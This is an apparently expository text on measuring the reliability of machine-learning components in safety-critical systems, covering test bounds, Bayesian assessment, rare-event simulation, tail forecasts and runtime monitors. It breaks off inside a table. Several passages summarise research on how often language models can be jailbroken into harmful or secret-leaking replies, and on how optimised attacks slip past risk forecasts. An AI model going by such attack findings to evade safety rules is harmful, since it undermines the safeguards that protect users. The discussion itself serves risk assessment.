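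Artificial tests have the same weakness as learned imitations, and Agnihotri and colleagues measured how much it matters. They took many networks that label every part of a street scene, all trained on the same ordinary pictures, and compared their scores on artificially damaged images with those on real photographs of fog, rain, snow and night. Averaged over all the kinds of damage, the correlation was 0.759. It was 0.867 for snow, but only 0.349 for fog and 0.270 for artificial brightness against real night. Artificial frost predicted performance in real fog better than artificial fog did, with a correlation of 0.680.

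Agnihotri and colleagues conclude that artificial damage can reliably stand in for real damage when comparing networks. That seems fair for the average, but it isn't enough to set an operating limit. A correlation of 0.349 accounts for only about 12% of the variation between networks. Even a perfect correlation would leave the error rate in real fog unknown, because every network could make twice as many mistakes there as in artificial fog without changing the ranking.

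The evidence on networks trained to resist small pixel changes is also mixed. *CTBENCH* (2024) tested them on handwritten digits with kinds of damage absent from their training. Training for certificates generally worked better than ordinary training, but it failed when the brightness changed. *On the Effects of Adversarial Perturbations on Distribution Robustness* (2026) reports that training on deliberately altered pictures can make a network worse at handling distribution shift, but that such alterations help in some situations. A certificate against small pixel changes is therefore weak evidence, in either direction, about how a network will cope with weather.

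For the stop-sign network, the developers would need to photograph real signs in real fog, with an instrument beside the camera to measure visibility. They wouldn't need to repeat the whole curve, because a few hundred signs at a visibility of around 200 metres could show whether the artificial fog was badly wrong. If the network made 20 errors per thousand at that visibility instead of 4, the limit of 250 metres would have to rise.

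## Bounding the failure rate from tests

The stop-sign network has a limit for fog, but its developers would need another curve for glare, another for rain, and some way to deal with conditions nobody has thought of. They can instead estimate how often the network fails in use, without finding the point at which it fails. They collect signs at random from the roads the car will drive on, run the network on each, and count the errors. Fog and stickers then appear in the sample about as often as they will in service, and nobody has to measure how severe they are.

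### When every test passes

Suppose the network has a probability *p* of failing on a randomly chosen sign. Its chance of passing *n* independent tests is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which is small if *p* is large. By convention, statisticians rule out any *p* that would have given a perfect record less than a 5% chance. The largest *p* left is the one for which (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so after a perfect record the developers can claim with 95% confidence that

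*p* ≤ 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

For more than a few dozen tests, this is close to 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. The table also gives the number of tests needed if the developers decide beforehand to tolerate one failure.

| Claim, with 95% confidence | Tests, no failures | Tests, one failure |
|---|---|---|
| At least 90% reliable | 29 | 46 |
| At least 95% reliable | 59 | 93 |
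| At most 1 failure in 10,000 | about 30,000 | about 47,400 |

The 29-test rule is common in trials of methods for finding flaws in metal. Nuclear engineers use 59 slightly differently, relying on a result Samuel Wilks published in 1941. They simulate a reactor accident 59 times, drawing the uncertain inputs at random each time, and take the highest fuel temperature. Each run has a 95% chance of staying below the 95th-percentile temperature, so the chance that all 59 do is 0.95⁵⁹, or just under 5%. The highest result is therefore a 95/95 bound. The same calculation gives the 59 hospitals needed to bound a tumour network's loss of performance.

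Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) explain in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* that the 95% means that if the failure rate were above the bound, a test record with no failures would have had at most a 5% chance of occurring. Readers can easily mistake this for a 95% chance that the failure rate is below the bound.

A network that only just meets the target, with a true failure rate of 1 in 10,000, has a 5% chance of passing the test by getting through 30,000 signs without an error. A network with a tenth of that failure rate would still fail about a quarter of the time. If developers retrain a network after it fails and run the same signs again, they learn very little from a perfect score, because they may have fixed only the errors on those signs, so they need 30,000 new signs for the second test.

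The tests must also be independent and represent real use. If a car films 100 signs and the developers cut the film into 30,000 frames, they have something closer to 100 tests, and the bound is about 3% instead of 0.01%.

### Conformal prediction

Many useful networks cannot achieve a perfect record. Conformal prediction, a related method, works with networks known to make mistakes. It replaces the network's single answer with a list of possible answers and guarantees how often the list will include the right one.

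Suppose the developers hold back 99 labelled pictures. For each one they record a score, such as 1 minus the probability the network assigned to the right answer. They sort the scores and take the 95th smallest, say 0.8. For a new picture, the program lists every answer with a score of 0.8 or less, meaning every answer the network gives a probability of at least 20%.

The right answer for the new picture also has a score. If that score is equally likely to fall in any of the 100 places in the ranking, it has a 95% chance of being among the lowest 95, in which case the right answer is on the list. This reasoning holds for any network, but a bad network will produce long lists, and a list such as "stop sign or speed limit" doesn't determine whether a car should brake.

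The assumption about the ranking, called exchangeability, is that every order of the 100 pictures is equally likely. Random draws from a single source satisfy it. If the developers took their 99 pictures in summer and the car drives in winter, the new pictures are more likely to have high scores, and the guarantee no longer holds.

Even when the guarantee holds, it is an average. If fog makes up 10% of use, the right answer could be on the list 99% of the time in clear air and only 59% of the time in fog, and the overall figure would still be 95%. The guarantee also averages over possible sets of held-back pictures, some of which give better coverage than others. The highest score among 19 pictures covers the next picture with 95% probability, since the twentieth has a 1-in-20 chance of scoring highest. Wilks's method needs 59 pictures because it gives 95% confidence that at least 95% of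 all future cases are covered.

### The Reliability Assessment Model

Developers can learn more from each picture by also testing slight variations of it. A network that reads a sign correctly but misreads most of its near neighbours is less reliable than its score suggests. Dong, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, combine such robustness tests with the operational profile in what they call a Reliability Assessment Model. Its formula is a weighted sum, like the one for fog and clear air:

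λ = Op₁λ₁ + Op₂λ₂ + …

Here λ is the probability that the network gets the next input wrong, Opᵢ is the share of inputs in use that fall in cell *i*, and λᵢ is the error rate in that cell. The cells are tiny regions of the input space, so they don't have to be defined by named conditions such as fog.

Dong and colleagues demonstrated the method on a challenge set by Siemens Mobility, in which a network sorts points in a square into two classes. They divided the square into cells small enough that every point in a cell should have the same right answer. They estimated from the distances between points of different classes that a width of 0.004 was safe, which gave 62,500 cells. They then estimated each cell's share of use by placing a smooth bump over every data point and adding up the bumps.

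To find the error rate in each cell, they drew random points there and counted the ones the network got wrong. If a cell contained labelled data, the label gave the right answer. For an empty cell, they took a majority vote among the network's own answers. They then multiplied each error rate by the cell's share of use and added the results, which gave a total of 0.49%. An unweighted average over the cells would have been lower, at 0.30%, because the network made most of its mistakes near the boundary between the classes, where many of the points were.

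Pictures have far too many possible cells to list, so the researchers trained a second network to compress each picture into 8 or 16 numbers and estimated the profile from those. They tested the regions around a sample of pictures, using a rare-event method for errors too uncommon to count directly. The table compares the model's estimates with the error rates on ordinary held-back tests.

| Data and network | Held-back test error | Model's estimate of λ |
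|---|---|---|
| Siemens challenge | 1.80% | 0.49% |
| Sparse artificial points | 8.00% | 0.83% |
| Dense artificial points | 0.79% | 0.52% |
| Handwritten digits, ordinary training | 2.35% | 0.047% |
| Handwritten digits, trained on altered pictures | 2.12% | 0.018% |
| Small photographs, ordinary training | 8.54% | 31.5% |
| Small photographs, trained on altered pictures | 16.28% | 9.7% |

Some of these gaps are worrying because, if the held-back data represent real use, the share that the network gets wrong is already a direct estimate of λ. Dong and colleagues attribute the low estimates for the points to the robustness of the networks. The vote in empty cells is another likely cause, because if a network is wrong throughout a cell, the vote will pick its wrong answer and the network will score perfectly. The researchers acknowledge that the vote fails in such cells, and among the sets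 of points, the gap is widest where the data are sparsest. The uncertainty also looks too small. For the Siemens challenge, the paper gives an upper bound of 0.4899%, but its formula and listed variance give about 0.88%.

For the small photographs, the two measures rank the two networks differently. The model assumes that inputs are spread evenly within each region, which here means random changes of up to 10% of the brightness range in every pixel value. Cameras rarely produce pictures like that, so the ordinary test may well be the better guide for everyday use.

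The researchers also tried the method on three applications. For a hospital tool that uses only 11 inputs to predict how severe COVID-19 will be in patients with cancer, the method's estimate agreed with one from 100,000 simple random samples. In a simulated underwater robot that recognises six kinds of object, training on altered pictures lowered the estimated failure rate. The same training did more harm to a real wheeled robot that reads five kinds of sign. Its average precision, a standard score for detecting objects, fell from 0.99 to 0.80, and Dong and colleagues warn that a loss this large can outweigh the gain in robustness.

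An error in the profile directly changes the estimated failure rate. The earlier example of clear air and dense fog has two cells, and its overall rate rose from 3 failures per thousand to 21 when fog's share of use went from 1% to 10%. If the assumed share is wrong, more tests within each cell will make the estimate more precise but won't correct it. A developer who can show only that fog's share is no more than 10% should report the rate as 21 failures per thousand.

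Dong and colleagues concede that the profile is hard to learn, because images have many dimensions, the data are sparse, and developers often collect similar numbers of each kind of object regardless of how common each is in real use. They also find it hard to justify treating the estimates for different cells as independent. They still doubt that any other method is as rigorous with weaker assumptions.

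### Why testing cannot show very high reliability

A developer can afford to label 30,000 signs. But a car that reads 50 signs a day and misreads 1 in 10,000 will make a mistake about every 200 days, and a million such cars will make 5,000 mistakes a day. Many safety targets are much stricter. The best known is for critical systems on civil aircraft, which must have less than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) considers this target reasonable because, even at that rate, one such system would give a fleet of 1,000 aircraft about a 10% chance of a catastrophic failure in 30 years, and each aircraft has many critical systems. By the 3/*n* rule, demonstrating that rate would take three billion hours of testing without a failure, or about 340,000 years.

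Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, calculated how long testers would wait to see one failure in a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. The average wait is 1.14 million years with one copy on test, and 114 years with 10,000 copies running at once. If a system seldom has to act, testers can shorten the wait by skipping its idle time. For a system that receives one input a month, the average wait with one copy falls to 16 days if each test takes a tenth of a second. Flight controls receive ten or more inputs a second, so they have almost no idle time to skip.

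Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar conclusion by asking what a perfect record predicts. If an observer starts with no idea of the failure rate and a program runs for a time *t*₀ without failing, the probability that it will run for a further time *t* is

*t*₀ / (*t*₀ + *t*)

A thousand good hours therefore give even odds of another thousand, but only a 9% chance of another ten thousand.

Finding and fixing faults doesn't solve the problem, because the common faults show up first. In one command-and-control system that Littlewood and Strigini examined, the estimated average time between failures rose less than fourfold, from 289 to 1,054 units, with nearly twelve times as much testing. They also cite data from large programs in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running.

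Mechanical engineers can make up for limited testing by building something stronger than it needs to be. Littlewood and Strigini point out that this depends on an identifiable stress, which software usually lacks. They conclude that testing alone cannot provide the highest levels of assurance without very strong prior beliefs about the system.

### Adding prior confidence

In Bayesian inference, the assessor expresses beliefs about the failure rate as a prior, a set of probabilities for the possible rates, and updates it with the test results. But few assessors can justify a complete prior, and if they pick a convenient curve, they add assumptions they never meant to make. When the tests produce few or no failures, those assumptions can determine the result.

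Conservative Bayesian inference requires only a partial prior. In the version that Zhao and colleagues apply to self-driving cars, the assessor states a confidence θ that the failure rate is no higher than an engineering target ε, and a lower bound on the rate. Infinitely many priors satisfy these constraints, and the method finds the one that gives the least support to the reliability claim after the tests.

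If the claim is that the failure rate is at most *p*, and the car has driven *n* miles without a failure, the least favourable prior allows only two rates. It places all of θ exactly at ε, the worst rate that still meets the target. It places the rest just above *p*, because a car that barely misses the required rate is the hardest kind of unsafe car to catch. The assessor's confidence in the claim is then at least

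θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − *p*)ⁿ]

In the worked example from Zhao and colleagues, the claim is that a car causes no more deaths per mile than human drivers, who caused about 1.09 per 100 million miles in the United States in 2013. The makers aimed for a rate 100 times lower, and the assessor is 90% confident that they achieved it. To be 95% confident that the car's rate is no higher than the human rate, the assessor needs 69 million miles without a death, compared with 275 million under the zero-failure rule.

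An assessor who starts with 90% confidence needs fewer miles to reach 95% because the driving only has to raise the odds from 9 to 1 to 19 to 1, a factor of about 2.1. A car that just misses the human rate has a 47% chance of covering 69 million miles without a death, and a car that meets the target has a 99% chance. Covering that distance without a death therefore multiplies the odds by 99/47, or about 2.1. If the assessor had started with only 10% confidence, the car would have needed 476 million miles, more than the zero-failure rule requires.

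No amount of driving can support a claim stricter than the engineering target, because the assessor has given no reason to believe the car is safer than that. Moving to a new city can also require much more driving. After driving its 69 million miles in one city, the car needs another 19 million in a second city if the assessor is 99% confident that the second city is no more dangerous. At 80% confidence, it needs about 170 million.

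A single failure can reduce confidence much more than the zero-failure rule suggests. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, consider a monitor that can fail either by raising a false alarm or by missing a danger. Suppose it misses one danger, and the assessor has not ruled out that a good monitor would never do so. Under the least favourable prior, the miss is then proof that the monitor is bad, and no later record can restore any confidence. Confidence can recover if the assessor can justify a tiny minimum rate for each kind of error, but in one example this takes about 10 trillion further correct decisions, roughly a thousand times as many as in an analysis that counts failures without recording their kind. An assessor who has only a total count may therefore be too optimistic, even with a method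 designed to be cautious. Salako and Muhammad also found that if the assessor has any doubt that the tests are independent, a very long perfect record eventually lowers confidence, since it may reflect a long spell of easy conditions.

The main objection is that the prior itself needs evidence. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) suggests that the method could reduce testing to a feasible amount, but only for a vehicle in which people already have fairly high confidence. In its worked example, that means being 90% confident, before any road test, that the vehicle's rate is about one death per 9 billion miles.

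A good record on earlier projects could provide such confidence. Littlewood and Strigini calculate that if a development method has succeeded *n* times out of *n*, and the assessor knew nothing about it beforehand, the chance that it succeeds next time is (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). Eight successes give the required 90%. But each success would have to be a car known to have met the target, and by the zero-failure rule, showing that for one car would take about 27 billion miles without a death.

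Zhao and colleagues suggest that the prior could also be based on a separate safety system that can stop the car and is simple enough for engineers to verify without relying on machine learning. Such a system could plausibly justify high confidence in the car, but the assessor could not use that level of confidence as a prior for the network alone.

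## Estimating failures too rare to appear in ordinary tests

Counting failures ignores near misses. If a stop-sign network reads 30,000 signs correctly, its developers can claim a failure rate of at most 1 in 10,000, whether it read every sign by a wide margin or hundreds of them only narrowly. The network gives each possible answer a score, and the gap between the right answer's score and the next highest shows how close it came to an error on each sign. With a measure like this, engineers can steer a simulation towards failure in stages, or extrapolate from the closest calls to estimate the risk of failure over a much longer exposure.

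### Reaching failure in stages

Direct sampling is a slow way to study rare failures because almost every sample is a success. To estimate a small failure probability *p* with a relative error of δ, testers need about 1/(*p*δ²) samples. For example, estimating a probability of 1 in 10,000 with a relative error of 10% takes about a million samples (Zuev, 2015, *Subset Simulation Method for Rare Event Estimation*).

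Few people will ever see a fair coin land heads 20 times in a row, but multiplying 20 halves together gives the chance, about 1 in a million. Multilevel splitting applies the same idea to failures by breaking a rare event into a chain of more common ones. Siu-Kui Au and James Beck introduced the structural engineering version, called subset simulation, in 2001 for tall buildings and bridges at risk from earthquakes.

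Suppose the developers of the stop-sign network have a simulator that produces fog, glare and blur as often as they occur in real use. They generate 1,000 pictures and record the lead for each. If 100 of the leads are below 6, the chance of a lead below 6 is about 0.1. The developers then make small random changes to those 100 pictures, such as slightly thicker fog or a different camera angle. They reject any change that takes the lead above 6. They reject changes towards rarer conditions more often than changes towards common ones, which keeps each condition in proportion to its share of real use. Once they have 1,000 pictures with leads below 6, they use the 100 smallest leads to set the next threshold.

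| Stage | Source of the 1,000 pictures | Lead of the worst 100 | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | All simulated use | Below 6 | 0.1 |
| 2 | Pictures with a lead below 6 | Below 3.5 | 0.1 |
| 3 | Pictures with a lead below 3.5 | Below 1.5 | 0.1 |
| 4 | Pictures with a lead below 1.5 | Below 0 (an error) | 0.1 |

The failure probability is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 1 in 10,000. Each stage after the first reuses 100 pictures, so the developers need only 3,700 in total. If those pictures were independent, the relative error would be about 19%, and direct sampling would need about 280,000 pictures to match it. The real error is larger, because the new pictures resemble the ones they came from. The developers also get about 100 pictures that the network gets wrong, which they can study.

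### Subset simulation on neural networks

*A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness* (Webb, Rainforth and colleagues, 2018) applies multilevel splitting to a small network that predicts whether two cars will collide. Formal verification had already shown that 172 of 500 statements about the network's behaviour could be false, and multilevel splitting found a counterexample to all 172. Direct sampling missed the 8 rarest, even with 10 billion samples. Multilevel splitting typically took 3 seconds, compared with 3 minutes for direct sampling, but each stage after the first still required about ten million runs of the network, because it made 1,000 small moves from each of 10,000 inputs.

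If a failure is impossible, the stages never reach it and the program never stops. Webb and colleagues therefore set a floor and reported zero for any estimate below it. In one experiment the floor was about 10⁻¹⁰⁹. A probability that small can only describe the random changes the researchers specified, because nobody knows the real conditions of use nearly that well. The researchers warn that the method may miss very rare counterexamples that an attacker could find.

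The lead is a natural score for a classifier, but many failures have no such measure. *SCARCE* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2026) builds a score from examples instead. It takes a network's internal numbers for known failures and known successes, and scores each new input by how close it lies to the failures. On altered handwritten digits, a million direct samples per digit gave a failure rate of 4.0 per thousand, and estimates using five such scores were all about 4.0 too. A standard version of subset simulation gave 9.6, 2.4 times too high, which Wang and colleagues attribute to a badly set threshold. Failures this common hardly need a special method, but they made it possible to check the estimates against direct sampling.

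The same researchers then estimated how often users would get a language model, the kind of network behind a chatbot, to break its safety rules. Their best score came within 2.6% of the reference figures on average, while a score that had worked well on the digits was off by 56.6%. The reference figures were themselves uncertain by about 28%, so the 2.6% is less impressive than it looks. The failures were also rare mainly because the researchers assumed that few users were attackers. The attacks worked 5 to 25% of the time, and the researchers multiplied that rate by the assumed share of attackers, which went down to 1 in 1,000 in the main tests. On a different style of attack, the error was about 42% until they refitted a correction with labelled examples of the new attacks.

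The paper's mathematical guarantee is of little help to someone making a safety claim. Under its assumptions, the estimate has at most a 5% chance of being more than 20 times the true probability, but a developer needs protection from an estimate that is far too low.

### Extrapolating from the worst cases

A town with a century of river records may want a wall that will hold back the worst flood in a thousand years. Its engineers can use extreme value theory, the mathematics of the largest values in a sample. Under fairly general conditions, the tail of the data approaches one of three shapes. In the simplest case, making the period ten times longer always raises the expected maximum by the same amount. If the river rises above 5 metres about once in 10 years and above 6 metres about once in 100, the forecast is that it will rise above 7 metres about once in 1,000.

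The extremes could level off or climb faster if the tail has a different shape, and a century of records may not be enough to tell which. The data may also break the theory's assumptions. *Assessing Extrapolation of Peaks Over Thresholds with Martingale Testing* (2025), an entry in a contest to estimate how often extreme rainfall occurs, notes that the theory mostly covers single quantities whose values are independent, but its own data showed a strong pattern across pairs of consecutive days.

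Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, applied this method to language models from 2024. For each query, they measured the probability *p* that the model would give a particular harmful answer. They converted this into a score,

ψ = −log(−log *p*)

and plotted each score against the logarithm of the share of queries that scored higher. They then fitted a straight line to the ten highest scores and extended it to larger numbers of queries. On this line, every tenfold increase in queries multiplies −log *p* by the same factor. The table gives an invented example, in which the developers have tested 1,000 queries and the last two rows are forecasts.

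| Number of queries | Highest probability of a harmful answer |
|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 1,000,000 (10⁻⁶) |
| 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 (10⁻⁴) |
| 10,000 | about 1 in 460 (10⁻²·⁶⁷) |
| 100,000 | about 1 in 60 (10⁻¹·⁷⁸) |

The exponent shrinks by a third at each step. Developers who asked each of the 1,000 queries once would almost certainly have seen no harmful answer.

In the main experiments, Jones and colleagues asked about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the worst result among 10,000 to 90,000. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50, compared with 2.4 orders for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores. The forecasts were within a factor of ten 72% of the time. If both figures cover the same forecasts, the other 28% must have missed by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average. Most of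 the probabilities were tiny, though, and the average absolute error was less than 0.02. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the simpler method.

They also forecast the chance of at least one harmful answer if the model replies once to each of *n* queries:

1 − (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂)…(1 − *p*ₙ)

This method is probably the closest equivalent to a fatigue calculation for a network, because it estimates the combined effect of many exposures that are each unlikely to cause a failure. Risk grows with the number of queries because each query is another chance of failure and a larger set tends to include worse queries. Forecasts from 1,000 queries had an average error of 1.3 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 20, for exposures of up to 500,000 queries. The researchers reached 500,000 by drawing repeatedly from a pool of 100,000, so a real deployment of that size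 could include worse queries than any in the pool.

Most of these tests measured the probability of one fixed sentence, which takes little computation but leaves out every other wording of the same information. In a smaller test that counted any reply containing a key word, the average error was 0.17 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 1.5. Jones and colleagues did not test what happens if the queries in deployment differ from those in the evaluation. They extrapolated by about three orders of magnitude at most, whereas popular models answer billions of queries a day.

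### Later tests of the forecasts

Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, tried the same forecast on real user prompts that had been flagged as toxic. Their score was based on the probability that a reply would begin with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models they tested. In one example, which they chose because the error was large, a forecast from 250 prompts was 1.8 orders of magnitude too low for a set of 2,050 others, only about eight times as many.

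They trace the error to several causes. Noise tends to make the forecasts too high, because the usual method treats the highest score in a sample as slightly less rare than it typically is. This fits the finding by Jones and colleagues that most of their forecasts were too high. The tail may also curve, which can push the forecast either way. The most dangerous cause is a rare kind of input that the evaluation happens to leave out. In one of their experiments, specially optimised attacks made up 0.32% of the prompts. A sample of 44 prompts has an 87% chance of containing none of these attacks, and a line fitted to such a sample describes only the ordinary prompts. A deployment of 891 prompts has a 94% chance of containing at least one attack.

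Schwarzer and Niekum propose changing the model so that its rare failures are easier to forecast. In their two main experiments, this reduced the squared forecast error by factors of 14 and about 60. But an accurate forecast doesn't make a model safe. When they trained a model to keep a password secret without a safeguard to keep the risk from rising, the forecasts improved while the highest chance of a leak rose from about 0.11 to over 0.5.

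Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, estimate the probability that a query draws any harmful reply, rather than one fixed sentence. They alter a copy of the model so that it misbehaves more often, sample from the copy, and weight each reply by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the copy. With 500 samples they could estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000, where sampling the original model directly would have had a 95% chance of producing no harmful replies.

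Angell and colleagues also found that harmless-looking changes in wording could shift a query's risk by several orders of magnitude, so the risk of one version is a poor guide to the risk of others. Their forecasts of the worst case on unseen queries were accurate, but the test was fairly easy. They randomly assigned 30% of 7,725 reworded questions to evaluation and the rest to deployment, so nearly every deployment question would have had a similar version in the evaluation set. More demanding tests are hard to arrange, and *Extrapolation in Statistical Learning with Extreme Value Theory* (2026), a review of the field, describes evaluating extrapolation as inherently difficult.

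### Failures that both methods can miss

A score can steer the search towards one kind of failure and away from another. Suppose fog gradually reduces the stop-sign network's lead, while glare has almost no effect until the sun is directly behind the sign, when the network fails at once. Fog causes a failure in 1 picture in 10,000, and glare in 3. The first 1,000 simulated pictures have a 74% chance of containing no glare failure. In that case the worst 100 pictures will probably all be foggy, later stages will explore thicker fog, and the final estimate will be about 1 in 10,000 instead of the true 4 in 10,000. About a quarter of runs would include a glare failure and give a much higher estimate, so developers should repeat the whole calculation and check whether the results disagree. If glare failures were a hundred times rarer, though, even dozens of runs might agree on an estimate that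 left them out. Structural engineers face this kind of problem too, and *Directional subset simulation method for reliability analysis* (2026) cites a paper devoted to counterexamples to subset simulation.

Extrapolating from the leads would miss the glare in the same way. Both methods also depend on how closely the simulator or the sampled queries match real use, and small mismatches matter more here than in ordinary testing. Schwarzer and Niekum prove that two sets of inputs can be almost identical by common statistical measures and still have worst cases that are arbitrarily far apart, if the deployment is large enough. A curve fitted to past extremes also can't include a mechanism that has not yet operated, and hydrogen had not yet operated when the Chicago tower was new.

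DNV, a Norwegian company that certifies ships and industrial equipment, has long worked on this problem. In a 2018 paper on the pitfalls of machine learning for tail events, Agrell, Eldevik and colleagues argue that basing safety-critical decisions on correlations alone is unsafe because it ignores what causes what. DNV's *AI + Safety* (2018) gives the example of a program that learned to recommend golf clubs from 8,500 shots. The program would be useless on the moon, where there is almost no air for the ball's spin to act on, so the club that gives the shortest shots on Earth would give the longest. Someone who knows the equation for the ball's flight can predict this without seeing any shots there.

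DNV's other example is Mercedes-Benz's new A-Class, which a Swedish magazine found in 1997 could roll over in a sudden swerve at fairly low speed. The company recalled the cars and redesigned the suspension. In the simplest model, a car tips before it slides if half the distance between its left and right wheels, divided by the height of its centre of mass, is less than the friction coefficient of its tyres. DNV thinks engineers should have been able to check this before they built the car, and recommends searching all plausible combinations of conditions instead of guessing in advance which ones are dangerous. Subset simulation would suit that search well because the weight on the inner wheels falls steadily to zero as a car approaches tipping, so it is a reliable score of how close the car is to tipping.

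DNV generally advises combining data with knowledge of causes. For the stop-sign network, developers can calculate how fog scatters light and when the sun will be behind a given sign, and use this to make sure the simulator includes both. They have no comparable equation for how the network will respond to the resulting image, so they still have to test it.

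## Monitors, fallbacks and reassessment in service

A car can be safer than the network it uses to read road signs if something else catches some of the network's mistakes before they do harm. The usual design has a runtime monitor that checks the network in service, a fallback that can take over, and a switch between them. *Synergistic Simplex* (Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues, 2026) traces this design to the Simplex architecture, which co-author Lui Sha pioneered for control systems. Simplex has two controllers, a capable one that nobody can verify and a simple one that engineers can. It switches to the simple one when the system gets close to an unsafe state.

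### What a monitor can check

*Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues, 2021) describes monitors for the environment, the network's health and its behaviour. The stop-sign car could use its visibility sensor as an environment monitor, and stop relying on the network when visibility falls below 250 metres. A health monitor checks for signs that the network's output is uncertain, such as an answer that changes when a program alters the picture slightly. Some health monitors are too slow for a car. Mohseni and colleagues mention one that had to run a steering network 128 times to estimate its uncertainty.

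A behaviour monitor checks the network's output against a rule. One rule in *Taming Silent Failures* (2025) was that a nearby pedestrian tracked by the system cannot vanish without leaving the area under watch. In 100 difficult driving scenarios, the network failed 31 times without internal warning, and the monitor caught 29 of those failures. It raised no false alarms in 100 ordinary scenarios. Both samples are small, so at 95% confidence the monitor might catch as few as 81% of failures, or raise false alarms in up to 3% of ordinary scenarios.

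A check on a directly measured quantity is the closest equivalent to a relief valve, which opens at a set pressure whatever made the pressure rise. For such a check, Bansal and colleagues use lidar, which measures distances with laser pulses, and a simple geometric program with no learned parts. The program is guaranteed to detect any obstacle at distance *x* whose height is at least *kx* + *b*, where *k* and *b* depend on the sensor and the program.

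With invented values of 0.01 for *k* and 0.1 metres for *b*, the program is sure to find an obstacle half a metre tall from 40 metres away. If the car takes half a second to react and then brakes at 6 metres per second squared, it can stop in that distance from about 69 km/h. For an obstacle 20 centimetres tall, the distance is 10 metres and the safe speed is about 30 km/h. Below those speeds, the car can stop in time even if the network misses the obstacle, whatever the reason for the miss.

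Lidar can detect the pole of a stop sign but not what the sign means. For traffic lights, Bloomfield and colleagues suggest limiting the car's speed wherever the map shows a light and the network has not reported one. The same check would work for stop signs, but not for new ones that the map doesn't show yet.

### Taking over

When a monitor raises an alarm, the car can slow down, switch to a simpler controller, ask a person to take over, or stop. Bloomfield and colleagues keep machine learning out of both the monitors and the recovery actions in their example, because the safety argument depends on higher confidence in those parts than in the network.

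An earlier version of the lidar design could only bring the car to a full stop, which made it very cautious. The newer design first sends the violated limit back to the network's side of the system and asks for another plan. If the new plan passes the same check, the car follows it; otherwise it stops. The guarantee still holds because the car only follows plans that have passed the check or makes its own safe stop. But the guarantee depends on a safe action always being available, which is harder to arrange for an aircraft about to land than for a car in a quiet street.

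### How much a monitor helps

Suppose a network in a car fails once in 1,000 uses and its monitor misses 5% of those failures. Then 5 failures in 100,000 uses get through, a twentyfold improvement over the network alone. If the monitor misses half of the failures because it shares a blind spot with the network, 50 in 100,000 get through and the improvement is only twofold. Adding another monitor helps only if it catches failures that the others miss. If a fifth of the failures are invisible to every monitor on the car, no combination of monitors can reduce the number that get through by more than a factor of five.

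The fallback can fail too. If it doesn't prevent harm in 2% of the failures that the better monitor catches, the total rises from 5 to 6.9 in 100,000.

Developers also need evidence for the 5%. By the zero-failure rule, the monitor must catch 59 real failures without a miss to show with 95% confidence that it misses no more than 5% of failures. A network that fails once in 1,000 uses needs about 59,000 uses to produce that many. Testing the network and monitor as one system to show directly that at most 5 uses in 100,000 go wrong takes about 60,000 uses. Splitting the problem in two therefore saves no testing if developers wait for failures to happen naturally. They can produce failures faster in a simulator, but they need the right mix of failures, since a monitor that catches every fog failure may miss every glare failure.

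Terrosi, Strigini and Bondavalli (2022), in *Impact of Machine Learning on Safety Monitors*, warn against multiplying a network's failure rate by a monitor's miss rate unless both rates come from the same pairing of network and monitor. The share of failures that a monitor catches depends on which failures the network produces, so it can change whenever the network does.

### Unfamiliar inputs and wrong answers

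Fog and missing pedestrians are known dangers. To catch dangers nobody has anticipated, many researchers have tried to build out-of-distribution detectors, which look for inputs unlike the training data. Most rely on the network's confidence or internal values. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that this approach has no easy fix. A network trained to tell cats from dogs learns only the features that separate them. If an aeroplane shares some of those features, the network may classify it as a cat with high confidence.

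A network trained on pictures of aeroplanes, cats and trucks was then shown dogs. A standard detector for unfamiliar inputs scored 0.537, where guessing would score 0.5. The score is the chance that the detector rates a random unfamiliar picture as stranger than a random familiar one. Training had never required the network to distinguish cats from dogs, so its internal numbers gave the detector little difference to find.

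Even a perfect detector of unfamiliar pictures would miss the errors that networks make on familiar ones. In *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction*, Zimmermann, Holzbach and Lerch (2026) tested whether three detectors could pick out the ordinary photographs in which a network had overlooked a person. The detectors scored between 52.5% and 54.3%, barely better than guessing.

The researchers then trained a monitor on the network's actual failures. It compares the network's internal numbers with those of a second, general-purpose vision network, and it scored 92.9%. When the monitor was set to reject about 5% of the safe pictures, the share of people the network found in the accepted pictures rose from 64.3% to 84.5%. The monitor helped much less on cartoons, sketches, bad weather and other unfamiliar pictures, where the share rose only from 29.1% to 34.2%. The paper's table does not support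 the figure of about 85% that its conclusion also gives for unfamiliar pictures.

*Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) combines several monitors for a network that finds runways in images from a landing aircraft. One checks that the aircraft's position and angle are within the operating domain, and another compares the image's brightness, colour saturation and similar properties with those of the training images. The last compares the network's internal numbers with those it produced when it answered correctly. The network was wrong on 20.2% of 2,212 artificial images, under a strict definition of a correct answer. The table restates the results as shares of the wrong and right answers.

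| Monitor | Wrong answers rejected | Right answers rejected | Error rate in accepted images |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% | 20.2% |
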